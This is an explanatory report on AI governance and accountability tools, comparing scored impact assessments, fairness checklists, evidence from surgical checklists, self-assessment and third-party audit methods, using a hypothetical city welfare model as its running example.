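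The section on reporting problems is more specific. Its questions cover whether people can report anonymously or confidentially, who in the company deals with serious concerns, and whether the company documents each investigation. It gives 72 hours as a rule of thumb for a timely response. But no question covers whether a person can get a decision reversed, so a company could answer "yes" to every question without ever changing an outcome.

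The UK government last updated the tool on 6 February 2026 and lists it as the outcome of a consultation. The published questions have no points or pass mark, and they don't require a company to fix any gaps it finds. The answers are mainly useful to managers who want a list of what is missing.

Singapore's AI Verify combines a questionnaire with technical tests of the model. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, launched it in 2022 and released the software as open source a year later. An organisation using it answers process questions on eleven principles, including accountability, and identifies the documents that support its answers. It also tests the model for fairness by comparing results across groups, for robustness by measuring how well the model performs on altered inputs, and for explainability by estimating how much each input contributed to an output.

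If the city used AI Verify, it might answer that it monitors fairness, and the tool's tests might then show that the model wrongly flags 12% of people with irregular incomes and 4% of people with regular salaries. Someone who read the answer and the test results in the same report could ask what the monitoring had achieved. None of the other three tools produces such test results. But the tests do not help answer most of the accountability questions, which are about the organisation.

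An organisation using AI Verify runs the software itself, chooses the test data and the measure of fairness, and decides whether to publish the report. AI Verify does not set a pass mark. The original toolkit tested models that classify cases or predict numbers, but could not test the language models behind chatbots. Singapore released Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit for those models, in 2024.

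### What a total hides

A single score gives a government a convenient way to sort systems by risk, so that it can apply stricter rules to the riskier ones. An adviser at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gave Kaye this reason for the Canadian score. But the score depends on choices that a reader of the result cannot see.

In Canada, officials choose the weights by judging how significant each question is compared with the others. They currently allow up to 55 points for data and up to 52 for impact on people. A system with the worst possible answers to all 20 impact questions and the maximum for the type of decision would have 60 points, or 35.5%, and could get another 24 in other areas while staying in level II. This is an extreme case, since a system that harmful would probably score high in other areas too. But under different and equally reasonable weights, its impact alone would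 put it in level III or IV. Finding the best weights would require comparing the scores of many systems with the harm they later caused.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat seems to regard scoring as unsettled, since its *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed scoring among the issues to consider in future reviews. The Secretariat has also added questions to its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* over the years. An earlier version had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so 30 points on that version is not equivalent to 30 points now.

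Adding up ratings creates another problem. "Little to no", "moderate", "high" and "very high" are ordinal ratings, which means that they have an order but no fixed distances between them. Nobody has measured whether "very high" is twice as bad as "moderate" or fifty times as bad. Suppose that a tool gives the four ratings 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and that a department rates two systems on four kinds of impact:

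| | Rights | Equality | Health | Income | Total with 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total with 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Very high | Little | Little | Little | 7 | 11 |
| System B | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Little | 7 | 7 |

The systems tie on the first scale, but A is clearly worse on the second. Both scales preserve the order of the ratings, and the ratings provide no basis for choosing between the scales.

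Adding up points also lets strong answers make up for a serious failure. A Canadian department can miss 15 of the 77 mitigation points and still get the full deduction. In the unemployment insurance assessment, which used an older version of the tool, the department earned two points for having a process for challenging decisions and two more for letting staff override the model. If the current values are similar, a department could lack both and make up the points with good documentation. The directive would still require it to offer any available way to challenge a decision, but the score would not show the problem.

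### Minimum thresholds and maturity levels

One alternative is to set a minimum for each important practice, so that high scores on other practices can't make up for falling below it. Another is to give each practice a maturity level, which describes how well established it is, for example from 0 (absent) through 1 (improvised), 2 (documented) and 3 (routine) to 4 (measured and improved). The table applies all three methods to the city, using invented figures.

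| Practice | Points | Minimum met? | Maturity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for bias | 20 of 20 | Yes | 4 |
| Logging changes | 20 of 20 | Yes | 4 |
| Training staff | 20 of 20 | Yes | 3 |
| Protecting data | 20 of 20 | Yes | 3 |
| Handling appeals | 0 of 20 | No | 0 |
| **Result** | **80 of 100** | **Fail** | **4, 4, 3, 3, 0** |

The total would satisfy an 80% rule like Canada's, even though a claimant who loses a payment by mistake has no way to get it back. Under the minimums, the city cannot launch the model until it has an appeals process. The maturity levels also show the gap, unless someone averages them. Averaging gives 2.8, which looks respectable, and again treats ordinal ratings as quantities. An assessor who needs a single figure could use the lowest level, which here is 0.

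Minimums work best where one failure is serious enough to stop a launch and people can agree on what counts as failure. Somebody still has to choose each threshold, and a threshold such as 30 days for an appeal can be as arbitrary as a weight. Passing also gives the city no reason to improve further. Canada's system partly relies on minimums, because some duties apply at every level, whatever the score.

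Maturity levels are better suited to planning improvements, since the city can see that its next step is to write down how appeals should work and then make the process routine. But they describe how an organisation works and do not measure the results for the people affected. The city could reach level 4 by tracking how quickly it closes appeals and getting faster every year, even if its officials wrongly rejected most of them.

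## Do checklists and self-assessments change what developers do?

A score or maturity level summarises the city's answers, but the city may have given them without changing how it builds or runs the welfare model. There is little evidence that AI checklists change systems, because researchers have mostly studied what practitioners think of them and whether people find them easy to use. The evidence from surgery is better, because hospitals can count deaths and complications before and after they introduce a checklist, but the results are mixed.

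### What developers wanted from a fairness checklist

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with the kind of people who would have to use it. Their 48 participants worked at 12 technology companies, mostly as product managers, data scientists and engineers. The researchers held 14 interviews about how teams dealt with fairness, and then 27 workshops in which participants marked items on a draft as easy or difficult and suggested changes. This qualitative study gathered opinions and did not measure whether the finished checklist made any product fairer.

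Many participants said their teams had no regular process for handling fairness problems. One data scientist said an engineer would occasionally spot something that looked unfair, and colleagues would work out a fix among themselves. One participant felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" for speaking up, and others worried that it could hurt their careers. Participants hoped a checklist would make fairness a routine question that anyone could ask. They also wanted it to protect fairness work when deadlines were tight, because tasks outside the official process were "the first things to go".

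Participants wanted the questions to come up when the team already pauses, such as before a launch. They asked for templates with examples, freedom to adapt the items to their product, and backing from senior managers. One participant recalled that teams used to release products despite accessibility problems, but said "now they definitely block shipping". A fairness checklist would ideally have the same effect. But this is one person's recollection, and the accessibility checklist may have been only part of the reason.

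They expected box-ticking under particular conditions:

- The checklist sets a number to reach, which a team can reach without making the product fairer.
- The company rewards product managers for appearing to have done the right thing.
- People treat a completed list as a guarantee, as one participant said had happened with software security.
- Engineers look only for technical fixes, when the problem may lie in what the product is for.

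Madaio and colleagues therefore left thresholds out of their checklist and used verbs such as "scrutinize" to start a discussion. However, an outsider can hardly check whether a team has scrutinised something. A question about the four-fifths ratio is easy to check, but a team may then work on the ratio and neglect everything else. The city could ask open questions while it is deciding whether to build a model and precise ones once there are results to report.

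Participants considered two items especially difficult: asking a range of affected people for their views and monitoring fairness after launch. Even teams that tested for fairness before a release typically didn't monitor it afterwards. A welfare claimant would probably care about these two items more than most of the others, so a team that completed only the easy ones could leave the claimant no better off.

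The participants probably also cared more about fairness than their colleagues did, since they had volunteered for a study of it. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts.

### Testing whether a tool is usable, or whether it works

Many tools have not been tested. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI, including checklists, documentation templates and software. They found some form of validation for 82 of them (36.3%), counting even a hypothetical case study or a test of the code. They counted Madaio and colleagues' fairness checklist as validated, for example, although it had not yet been piloted with teams.

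The 82 validated tools also focus mainly on developers. While 78% address developers' work, only 18.3% address the work of an organisation's leaders, and 9.8% address the people a system affects. The small share for leaders is a problem if the participants in the checklist study were right that fairness work depends on support from senior managers.

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined what the tests measured in 37 publications about 27 tools. They distinguished usability, which is how easily people can use a tool, from effectiveness, which is whether using it causes the intended change. To test the usability of the city's checklist, a researcher might watch officials fill in the question about appeals. To test its effectiveness, the researcher would have to find out whether the checklist led to faster or more accurate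 decisions for claimants. This requires a comparison, for example with similar offices that haven't adopted the checklist yet.

Most of the evaluations were about usability. Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness, and not all of those measured it. Two reported on "initial effectiveness", one in a classroom and the other in pilot workshops. Another asserted that its workshop guide was effective, and the fourth noted that user-experience measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

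The settings were often artificial. In several evaluations, one person worked alone with a tool on a public dataset, such as US census data from 1994. Some researchers recruited only computer science students, or only fellow employees at a large company. These studies can uncover real problems. In one, almost half the participants could not correctly interpret what a model had done using the tool alone. But the tests leave out workplace pressures, such as a manager who might refuse to delay a launch.

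Berman and colleagues also noticed that many designers want a tool to fit into a team's existing routine, as the participants in the checklist study did, even though people build these tools because the existing routine produces unfair or opaque systems. A checklist that takes five minutes and interrupts nobody would do well in a usability test, but it might achieve nothing because it leaves that routine unchanged.

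This review covers a varied sample of tools chosen from a search in late 2022, and it uses only public documents. Companies may have better evaluations that they have not published, but a government cannot rely on those when deciding which tool to recommend.

### Tools with faulty measures

A tool could also make matters worse by giving developers false confidence. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed AI governance tools that governments and international organisations publish or promote. Their review, for the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, reported that more than 38% of the tools mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that scholars had found problematic when used on AI systems. According to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, the review covered 18 tools, which would make that seven tools.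 Some of the tools and techniques came from companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google, which also build many of the systems that people use them to measure.

One problem is using a measure outside the setting it was made for. If the city applied the four-fifths hiring rule to its welfare model and the model passed, the city would still not know how many of the flagged people had done nothing wrong.

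This was a review of documents, so it does not show how often developers used the faulty measures or whether anyone was harmed. It also counts tools that only mention a measure together with tools that build it into software. Even so, a developer who trusts a government's recommendation may have no reason to look for these faults.

Kaye (2025), in *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, compared how people had used tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore. She concluded that governments should assess such tools before publishing them, but that some shortcomings may become clear only once people use them. A government would therefore need to keep checking a tool after its release, much as it would an AI system.

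### What happened with checklists in surgery

In 2008, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery, which became the basis of a 19-item checklist. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, staff confirm the patient's identity, introduce themselves by name and role, and check that the patient has had any antibiotics they need.

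*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison for hospitals across the province. Neither study assigned hospitals at random.

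| | Eight hospitals, 2007–2008 | 101 Ontario hospitals, 2008–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for adoption | The hospitals were pilot sites for a WHO programme | The province planned to publish each hospital's compliance |
| Support | A local leader, backing from management, training and a visit from the researchers | A special programme or training at 97 hospitals, with no compulsory team training |
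| Size | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 109,341 operations before, 106,370 after |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after (not significant) |
| Evidence of use | Staff completed all six of the safety steps that researchers tracked for 34.2% of patients before and 56.7% after | Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from July 2010 |

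The last row is the most relevant to self-assessment. Results improved a lot in the eight hospitals, even though researchers recorded many missed steps, but hardly changed in Ontario, where hospitals reported almost perfect compliance. The two figures measure different things, because a team can use a checklist and still omit a step. Still, given Ontario's results, a very high reported completion rate is weak evidence of a benefit.

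One explanation is that some Ontario teams completed the form without doing what it was for. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial to accompany the Ontario study, doubted the compliance figures (The Hospitalist, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, 2014). Urbach and colleagues also thought poor adherence might explain the result. They cited a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death were 77% lower than before for patients whose teams had completed it, and no lower for the others. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because staff may skip a checklist in an emergency, for example, when the patient is already more likely to die.

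Nobody measured how carefully the Ontario teams used their checklists, so the claim that they adopted them only on paper is an interpretation. Nearly all the hospitals ran some kind of programme to introduce the checklist, which suggests that many took it seriously.

The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. People often perform better when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). The study could not rule this out, although results improved by similar amounts whether or not an observer was in the room. There was also less room for improvement in Ontario. At the first study's hospitals in high-income countries, including one in Toronto, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant either.

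The Ontario result does not prove that checklists are useless either. The odds of death fell by an estimated 9%, and the data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the fall was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in 106,370 operations, which would be well worth a few minutes of each team's time. But the study makes it very unlikely that the checklist halved deaths in Ontario.

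Later evidence has not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that adverse events after surgery did not improve consistently. In one of those studies, from the United States, infections after colorectal surgery fell by half, but overall deaths did not change significantly.

At one hospital in the first study, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% after staff began using the checklist, even though they completed all six tracked steps about as often as before (for 94.1% of patients before and 94.2% after). If the checklist caused that fall, it must have done so through something else, possibly the introductions and briefings, which the researchers couldn't track. This is a single hospital, and other changes may explain the result. But it fits the hope that a checklist for AI would be useful mainly because it makes people talk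 to one another.

AI development is a harder case for checklists than surgery. Surgeons repeat similar operations, largely agree on the basic safety steps, and usually learn within 30 days whether the patient has recovered. A city might not find out for years that its model wrongly flagged someone, and people disagree about what a fair model would be. Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a closer comparison, because engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks, but there is little research on whether those checklists work. Compulsory surgical checklists had no clear effect on deaths in 101 hospitals, so a government should check whether a compulsory AI questionnaire works rather than assume it will.

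### When public bodies report on themselves

According to *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), public agencies often adopt AI because they are short of money. This creates pressure to keep the safeguards light, and they may end up "performative and ineffective".

In 2023, the New York State Comptroller published an external audit of how several New York City agencies, including the police and the education department, governed AI. He called their approaches "incomplete and ad hoc". Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reported that a follow-up by his office found the city had only partially implemented his recommendations by April 2026. The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun a process for assessing risks. But it still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent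 standards across agencies and no formal process for the public to raise concerns.

The Comptroller's office repeatedly pointed out that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools and that some risk assessments were voluntary. The city replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. A longer list may mean that agencies are reporting more fully or using more AI, and without a complete inventory nobody can tell how many tools are missing.

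New laws require the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will assess the tools and set up a complaints process. The office was due by June 2026. According to Route Fifty, the city had budgeted for six positions by the summer but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

The audit covers rules and procedures, so it cannot establish whether the city's tools harmed anyone. But it shows that an outsider with access can find gaps that remained after three years of self-reporting.

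Canada has a similar problem with missing entries. Its federal departments must publish their Algorithmic Impact Assessments, so anyone can read and criticise them, but it is much harder to find out which required assessments are missing. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* mentions a register, compiled outside the assessment process, that lists 303 AI applications in Canadian government agencies.

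The rules do not cover every institution or system, so subtracting the number of published assessments from 303 would not give the number of violations. To measure compliance, someone would have to decide which systems in the register fall under the rules and look for an assessment of each one. The government could make this much easier by publishing a complete inventory that links each system to its assessment or gives the reason it doesn't need one.

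### The case for self-assessment and the case against it

Self-assessment gives the assessors better access to evidence. The city's own staff can look at the data they discarded, the models they rejected and the complaints that never reached a manager. An outsider might not know that these exist.

Staff can also act earlier than auditors. They can abandon the idea of a welfare model after a single meeting, before anyone has built it, while an auditor who arrives after launch can at best recommend an expensive change. But organisations may not be making much use of this advantage. Only 17.1% of the validated tools that Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed address the first stage, when an organisation decides whether AI would help at all, while 59.8% address choosing and training the model.

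A third advantage is low cost. The eight hospitals each introduced the surgical checklist within a month, and Haynes and colleagues described this as neither costly nor lengthy, though the hospitals already had the main equipment they needed. The city can complete a questionnaire cheaply, but consulting claimants and monitoring the model for years would cost much more, and those are the parts developers expected to find difficult.

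The main objection to self-assessment is that the assessor has an interest in the result. One participant told Madaio and colleagues, "I get paid to go fast," and someone in that position may sincerely decide that a doubtful answer is good enough. Berman and colleagues also cite research which found that companies can turn impact assessments to their own advantage.

A missing assessment or an unlisted tool is harder to detect than a bad answer. Reviewers can see that two answers in the Canadian unemployment insurance assessment conflict because the department published it. They can't review an assessment that a department never started, or question a tool that an agency left off its list.

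Finally, a self-assessment may have no consequences. If the city's staff discover that appeals take six months and the launch goes ahead anyway, the discovery does not help claimants. Someone needs the authority to delay the launch. Teams apparently had that authority once accessibility problems became grounds for blocking a release.

It also matters which measure the consequences are tied to. Ontario published how often each hospital used the checklist, which gave hospitals a reason to report high numbers whether or not patients did better. If a government publishes the share of its AI systems with a completed questionnaire, its departments will have a reason to complete questionnaires. Publishing how many wrongly stopped payments each department had restored, and how quickly, would direct attention to claimants, but someone outside the department would have to check the figures.

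## How does a third-party audit of an AI system work?

Suppose the city reports that it answered 190 of 212 appeals within 30 days. A claimant cannot check that figure, but a third-party auditor could. Several proposals for auditing AI use a procedure taken from accounting.

### Three parties and two levels of assurance

Accountants distinguish three parties to an assurance engagement. The responsible party, here the city, answers for what the auditor examines. The practitioner, such as an audit firm, is independent of the city and draws a conclusion. The intended users, such as claimants and councillors, rely on that conclusion. In Bovens's terms, the city is the actor and the intended users may be its forum.

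The practitioner also states how much confidence the work supports. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, has two levels:

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work on the appeals figure | Interview the appeals manager and compare the figure with earlier quarters | Also recalculate the figure from the log and check a sample of case files |
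| Form of the conclusion | "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the figure is wrong" | "In our opinion, the figure is correct" |

Reasonable assurance is a higher level than limited assurance, but it falls short of certainty. A reader who overlooks the cautious wording of a limited-assurance report may mistake it for an endorsement.

Financial auditors choose among four standard opinions: the accounts are fair, they are fair except for a stated problem, they are misleading, or the auditor lacked the evidence to give an opinion. AI auditing has no widely adopted equivalent, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024). "Passing" an audit may therefore mean different things for different AI systems. The EU's rules for auditing very large online platforms are an exception, with three possible outcomes: positive, positive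 with comments, and negative.

### From commission to follow-up

An audit begins when a body such as the city, its council or a regulator commissions it. That body usually has a say in what the auditor will examine. Suppose the council hires a firm to audit the welfare model.

The firm and the council first agree on the scope, for example version 3 of the model and all appeals from July to September. The firm should state in its report what the audit left out. The academics who audited pymetrics examined only one of the company's products, so their findings don't cover the others. After agreeing on the scope, the firm learns how the system works through a questionnaire or staff interviews.

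The audit then needs criteria. Lam and colleagues accept only criteria, such as the 30-day limit for appeals, that an auditor can check with evidence they can realistically get. The firm also needs access to the model, the records and the staff, and the city may have to obtain some of this access from its vendor.

The city then submits its evidence. The auditors decide whether the documents, if accurate, would satisfy each criterion, and ask for more documents or interviews where they would not. After that, they check whether the evidence is accurate. They might watch an analyst extract the appeals from the database and recalculate the total, or spend a morning at the appeals desk. Separating these steps is useful because a well-written log can satisfy a criterion on paper and still contain false dates.

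In a finding, the auditors compare what they saw with the criterion. They might write that 22 of the 212 appeals took longer than 30 days, and that in 15 of those cases the city was waiting for records from the vendor. The city usually sees a draft. Lam and colleagues would let it correct factual errors and point out omissions that materially affected the report. The city could show, for example, that two of the late claimants had withdrawn their appeals, but it could not have the finding removed for being embarrassing.

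The auditors then finalize their opinion and publish the report. Lam and colleagues would require it to show at least whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the formal opinion. The report may also describe the system, the work done, the level of assurance and the auditor's independence. Many AI audits, however, are never made public because the client's contract keeps them confidential.

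The last step is to check whether the audit led to changes. Lam and colleagues' procedure ends with a certificate that records the outcome, so a later check would have to be arranged separately. In an earlier survey of AI auditors, more than 65% felt their work lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time. The city could therefore complete an audit and still answer appeals late.

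### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues proposed the criterion audit, which requires public and standardised criteria, a narrow aim (usually compliance with a particular law), trained and accredited auditors, and at least partial publication of the results. At the time, AI auditors were still learning mostly on the job.

Lam and colleagues all worked for BABL AI, a company that sells such audits, and they illustrate the method with the criteria they use for New York City's law on hiring software. Eight criteria concern the statistics on how the software treats different groups, three concern governance and three concern risk assessment. The law explicitly requires only the statistics. Lam and colleagues added the other six because they think an auditor cannot judge whether the statistics are reliable without knowing who produced them and which risks those people considered.

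The detailed requirements show how many choices can lie behind a single ratio. The company has to:

- justify what it counts as a positive outcome, since interview rates and hiring rates can give different ratios
- list the settings that an employer can change and explain the defaults that affect who gets selected
- state how uncertain each ratio is
- identify a person or committee accountable for bias who can influence changes to the product, with evidence that they did this work before the audit began
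- show that it assessed the tool's risks within the past year.

Software that breaks the four-fifths rule can still pass the audit if the company justifies why a group does worse. Meeting all the criteria therefore does not show that the software treats groups equally, since the company may only have measured a gap and explained it.

The different parts of the audit are supposed to inform one another. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, the auditor who reads it should tell the colleague checking the statistics, because a ratio that counts everyone on the list as selected would not reflect this.

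An auditor can test a system directly or verify tests that the company has already done. Lam and colleagues designed their criteria for the second approach, which is cheaper when a company has many systems and its own audit team. They also argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be too close to the work to judge it critically, but they acknowledge that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. Verification depends on what the company decided to test. If the city never compared people with regular and irregular incomes, an auditor who only checks its calculations might find them all correct and miss the model's main fault.

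### How an internal audit differs

A company's own audit team can produce the tests and documents that an outside auditor later verifies. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, sets out a procedure for such a team. It is called SMACTR, after its stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors review what the system is for and whom it could harm.
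2. **Mapping.** They identify the people involved and interview them about how the team works and who makes decisions.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents that the developers should have produced, such as descriptions of the data and the model.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with what the company expected, and draw up a plan to reduce the risks before it decides whether to launch.

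Much of this resembles the outside firm's work. The main differences are that the criteria come from the company's own ethical principles, the auditors work while the system is still being developed, and they report to managers. SMACTR therefore has the usual strengths and weaknesses of self-assessment.

### Interviews and a maturity matrix

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that an outside assessor examine the whole development process, which SMACTR also covers. They call their method assurance rather than auditing because they associate audits with finding fault after launch, and they want assessors to help improve a system from the start.

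The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities that the system affects. A responsibility matrix like the city's shows how involved each role should be at each stage, so the assessor can use it to decide whom to ask about what. The assessor then asks questions from an interview protocol. For example, leaders explain which alternatives to AI they considered and what would make them shut the system down, while end-users describe how they use its output to make decisions. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents.

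The assessor then completes a maturity matrix. The report template lists 41 topics, from the system's purpose to its monitoring, and the assessor rates each one twice. One rating is for the process, which comes mainly from the interviews, and the other is for the outcome, which comes from the documents and other materials. The levels are 1 (lagging), 2 (basic), 3 (intermediate) and 4 (industry-leading). The worst result in each stage of development determines that stage's rating:

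| Worst result in the stage | Rating of the stage |
|---|---|
| The assessor could not rate a topic for lack of access | 1: inadequate access |
| Level 1 | 2: falls short of baseline expectations |
| Level 2 | 3: meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice |
| Level 3 or 4 | 4: meets best practice |

The system's overall rating is the same as its worst stage's rating, which avoids the problem with adding up points. But the method treats all topics as equally important, so poor documentation could lower the rating as much as having no way to switch the model off. A city that expects a rating of 2 might also prefer to withhold a record and get a 1, since "inadequate access" sounds less damaging than falling short of the baseline. Readers should therefore look at the individual ratings, which the template also includes.

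The levels leave a lot to the assessor's judgement. In the matrix published by DSSG, the Data Science for Social Good programme, a team reaches level 3 on risks by considering all the likely and highly damaging ones, and level 4 by considering a "sufficient number" of risks. Two assessors could easily disagree about what is sufficient. The matrix also contains an obvious slip at the first stage, where a team gets the top level for outcomes if it has "not" incorporated what the people involved told it.

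### What the two trials found

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems, each at an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already decommissioned. The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four employees for the first system and seven people for the second.

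The interviews revealed problems that a test of the models would probably have missed. The firm had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was feasible. According to its designer, the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". An end-user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing, but had no way to find out. Staff had also changed in both projects, and some who remained struggled to remember the early decisions. Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation can do only one assessment, it should probably come early.

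The trials also showed problems with the method. One end-user found the questions remote from their work and thought people seeking housing might not understand them at all. Neither trial included anyone from the affected communities, so this concern remains untested.

Six experts then commented on the method after a roughly ten-minute presentation. Three had worked for large financial companies, two were lawyers at a car company and one directed a non-profit. Most found the method comprehensive and thought professionals could learn it easily. One considered it too general, another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and a third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment.

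This is weak evidence that the method works. Kim and colleagues designed the method, applied it and judged the results themselves. They used the first trial to design the matrix, so its success there was not an independent test. They had no comparison group, so a few hours of ordinary conversation with the same staff might have uncovered the same problems. Nobody checked whether a second assessor would give the same ratings, or whether either organisation improved. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the research.

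The researchers also collected no data, model results or documentation from either system, and their rules require the lowest rating when an assessor cannot rate the outcomes. They therefore tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the complete procedure. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say a proper test would randomly assign the method to some projects, help the organisations carry out the recommendations, and compare the results over several years.

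### What each kind of access allows an auditor to conclude

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares what auditors can learn from different parts of an AI system. The table adds two sources of evidence: outputs collected by outsiders at one end, and the organisation's own records and staff at the other.

| Access | What an auditor of the welfare model could establish | What would remain unknown |
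|---|---|---|
| Outputs collected from outside, such as letters shared by claimants | That the city stopped particular payments, and perhaps a pattern among them | Whether those claimants are typical, and whether the model or an official caused the decision |
| Queries, with inputs the auditor chooses | How this version responds to particular claims, even before launch | Why the developers built it this way, and what officials do with the result |
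| Training data | Which people are missing and which labels look wrong | How the finished model behaves |
| Training procedure | What the developers rewarded the model for and which checks they ran | How the finished model behaves |
| Structure without the trained values | Which information the model uses and how its parts connect | How the finished model behaves |
| The complete trained model | How it responds, and what happens inside it | What the developers intended, and how the city uses it |
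| Internal records and staff | Who made a decision, what they knew and whether appeals work | How the model behaves, unless someone also tests it |

Auditors cannot determine how a finished model behaves from its training data, training procedure or structure alone, because models that share one of these can still be very different. An auditor who finds few people with irregular incomes in the training data has good reason to suspect a fault, but has not shown that there is one. Cen and Alur therefore argue that auditors should always be able to query the trained model. Queries also reveal less about the company's technology than other kinds of access, and auditors can keep the same test when the developers change the model's design. However, the results apply to the city's decisions only if the auditor queries the version that the city uses, with the same settings.

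Access to more than a system's outputs can show an auditor what to test. Around 2017, an objective in Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes". This unintentionally promoted emotional content, and Facebook's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who saw the training procedure earlier might have questioned the weighting, but would still have needed outputs to determine its effects.

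An auditor who can query the model also needs to run enough queries. Suppose the auditor tests it on old claims from people who did nothing wrong, 50 with irregular incomes and 50 with regular salaries. The model flags six people in the first group (12%) and two in the second (4%). If the model treated the groups alike, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in seven. With 500 claims in each group and the same percentages, it would occur less than one time in 100,000.

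Cen and Alur compare this kind of test to a legal presumption. If the model is presumed to treat people equally, the auditor has to prove otherwise, and the small sample lets the model pass. If the model is presumed unfair until the city shows that any gap is acceptably small, the same sample makes that harder for the city to show. Someone has to choose the presumption, and how much error to tolerate, before the auditor sees the results.

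Auditors don't always want more inside access. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) quotes a journalist who said that inside access "can actually be a trap" because the company controls what the auditor sees. The journalist preferred to study outputs, since these are what affect people. But collecting them from outside can be risky. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising with data donated by users. A claimant group that collected letters about stopped payments could find a serious pattern without the city's permission, though it would probably need the city's records to find out who was responsible.

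### How mature is the field?

Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 people at 24 organisations who audit AI or build tools for auditing it, and catalogued 390 tools, including software, checklists and statements of principle. More than 180 help auditors set or manage standards, and more than 110 help measure a model's performance. Only about a dozen give auditors controlled access to companies' data or models, and a similar number help people campaign for changes after an audit. Two help communicate the results. An auditor can therefore find many tools for measuring the welfare model's errors, but few for getting the records or making the city respond.

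The practitioners often said that getting data was an obstacle. One said that companies tend to let in people who are willing to say nice things about the technology. Those who got data could still spend most of their time making sense of it. A government auditor estimated that working out what the tables and columns meant was 90% of the work. The researchers found no tools designed for managing or processing audit data.

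Some participants also doubted the methods used in popular tools. The most popular performance tool the researchers found on GitHub, a site for sharing software, was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. Other scholars have argued that such estimates are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for deciding whether someone deserves redress. For example, a chart showing that income contributed most to a claimant's score would not establish that the city was right to stop the payment.

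The search for tools ended in September 2023, so the exact numbers are out of date, and it covered mainly English-language tools from Western organisations. A count of tools is also weak evidence of how well auditors use them.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews system integration audits, a narrower kind of audit that examines how the parts of an AI system work with one another, with the people around them and with other systems. For example, the welfare model might score claims accurately while the payment software stops a claimant's payment before an official has read the file. Aviation has had audits for such faults since the 1960s. Among 4,259 documents about AI auditing, the researchers found 58 that treated integration as a central concern.

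About two-thirds of the 58 are concepts or proposals, and fewer than 5% cite an established standard or certification. Together they describe more than 28 approaches for assessing 33 qualities, such as fairness and robustness. Nearly three-quarters use an internal approach, and more than half never use the word "auditor". Some measure only a model's accuracy and present it as the performance of the whole system, a mistake that an integration audit should prevent.

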